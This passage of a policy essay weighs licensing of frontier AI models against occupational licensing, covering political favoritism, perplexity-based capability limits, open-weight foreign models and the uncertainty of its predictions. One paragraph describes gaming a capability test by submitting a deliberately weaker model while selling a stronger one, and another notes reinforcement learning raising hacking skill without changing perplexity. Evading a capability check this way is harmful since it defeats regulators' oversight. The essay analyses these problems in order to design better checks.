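Political favoritism may be a greater danger here than capture by the industry. Conner points out that officials could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate dispute with the Defense Department, so even a sincere safety decision could look like retaliation. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS News in November, revealed that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI center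 to report to it informally. Occupational boards offer little guidance on this problem because their members usually favor their own profession and few governors care who gets a barber's license.

### Limits on capability

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026).

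Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For example, a model that gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity, and companies would have to show new safeguards before going below it.

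This measure is useful because it is a single number, it changes fairly smoothly as models improve, and a company can calculate it before turning the model into a product. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. A company at the limit could use reinforcement learning to make its model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

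Perplexity measures a model's ability better than extra credit hours measure an accountant's, but both are convenient numbers used as proxies for what the public cares about.

Companies could also game the test in a different way than people game an occupational exam. A would-be barber wants a high score, so the examiner only has to prevent cheating that raises it, but a company facing a capability limit wants its model to score badly. It could submit a version that predicts the chosen text poorly and sell a better one. An inspector would therefore need access to the model that customers use and to models that the company uses only internally.

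OpenAI and Anthropic compete, so each has an interest in a measure that restricts the other more. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, so the reply was more than an attempt to block the idea. An outside body should still choose the measure. If the leading companies set the limits themselves, they will, much like North Carolina's dentists, have both a sincere concern for safety and a financial interest in the result. An agreement among competitors on how good their products may be might also violate antitrust law. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki have separately called for an international body that could slow development. Such a body could choose the measure independently, if governments agreed to create it.

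### Open-weight models and foreign developers

A regulator can stop a company from publishing an open-weight model, but can't recall the copies once it is published. The American framework leaves these models out, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). By August, officials were considering adding them, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

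The best open-weight models are Chinese and not far behind the leading closed models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best one about three months behind in early December. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The suspension of Fable 5 illustrates the problem, because one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

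A license that delays a dangerous ability can protect the public only until the delay ends or an unlicensed model offers the same ability, whichever comes first. If an unlicensed model offers it after six months, a one-month review provides at most one month of protection. A one-year ban provides at most six months, and for the remaining six it restricts only the people who obey it.

A six-month delay may still be very valuable. If defenders can use the restricted model during that time, they can find and repair software flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. This is the best argument for giving trusted partners early access, but it holds only if hospitals and water companies install the repairs. Delay is less useful against a biological weapon, because there may be no quick repair.

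Delaying an American release could change the gap itself. It would slow foreign developers too if they learn from the published outputs of American models. But customers who can't get an American model may pay a foreign company instead and finance its next one. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the recent restrictions could help Chinese competitors in this way. Three weeks without Fable 5 is too short to show which effect is larger.

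A government could extend its reach by regulating the large computing centers that train models, and *Certified Safe* recommends better methods for detecting such training. These measures would catch an American company that trained without permission. A Chinese company training in China would need permission only if its own government required it, so a license meant to prevent a global disaster eventually needs some agreement between countries. Occupational licenses don't have this problem, since unlicensed electricians working abroad don't endanger homes in the United States.

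### Confidence in these predictions

The best-supported prediction is that a costly license would leave fewer frontier developers. Studies of workers and childcare centers both found less entry under stricter rules, and the economics of fixed costs supports the same prediction. Large developers will probably also influence the details of the rules, because they have most of the expertise and already get access that smaller companies don't. The size of either effect is unknown, and the effect on the number of developers could be small because training a frontier model already costs so much.

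Examiners will probably miss important faults before release, though this prediction is less certain. Cruise passed every stage of California's permit process, and Mythos 5 caused trouble soon after a government review. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and nobody knows how many faults developers fixed because they expected an examination.

We can only guess whether licensing would prevent a catastrophe, because no occupational study measures harm on that scale. Waiting for better data won't help. Suppose the probability of a trillion-dollar disaster is 2 percent a year without a license and 1 percent with one. That reduction is just enough to justify the $10 billion annual cost. By the same calculation as for the electricians' fires, a researcher would need to observe about 2,350 years under each policy to have a good chance of detecting it.

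Regulators can learn faster from smaller incidents. Before each release, they could record which failures their tests predict and how often those failures should occur, then compare those forecasts with the incident reports that California and New York require. If the tests failed to predict minor incidents, regulators would have little reason to trust them to predict major ones. Accurate forecasts would be encouraging, although a model that causes few small accidents could still cause a very large one.
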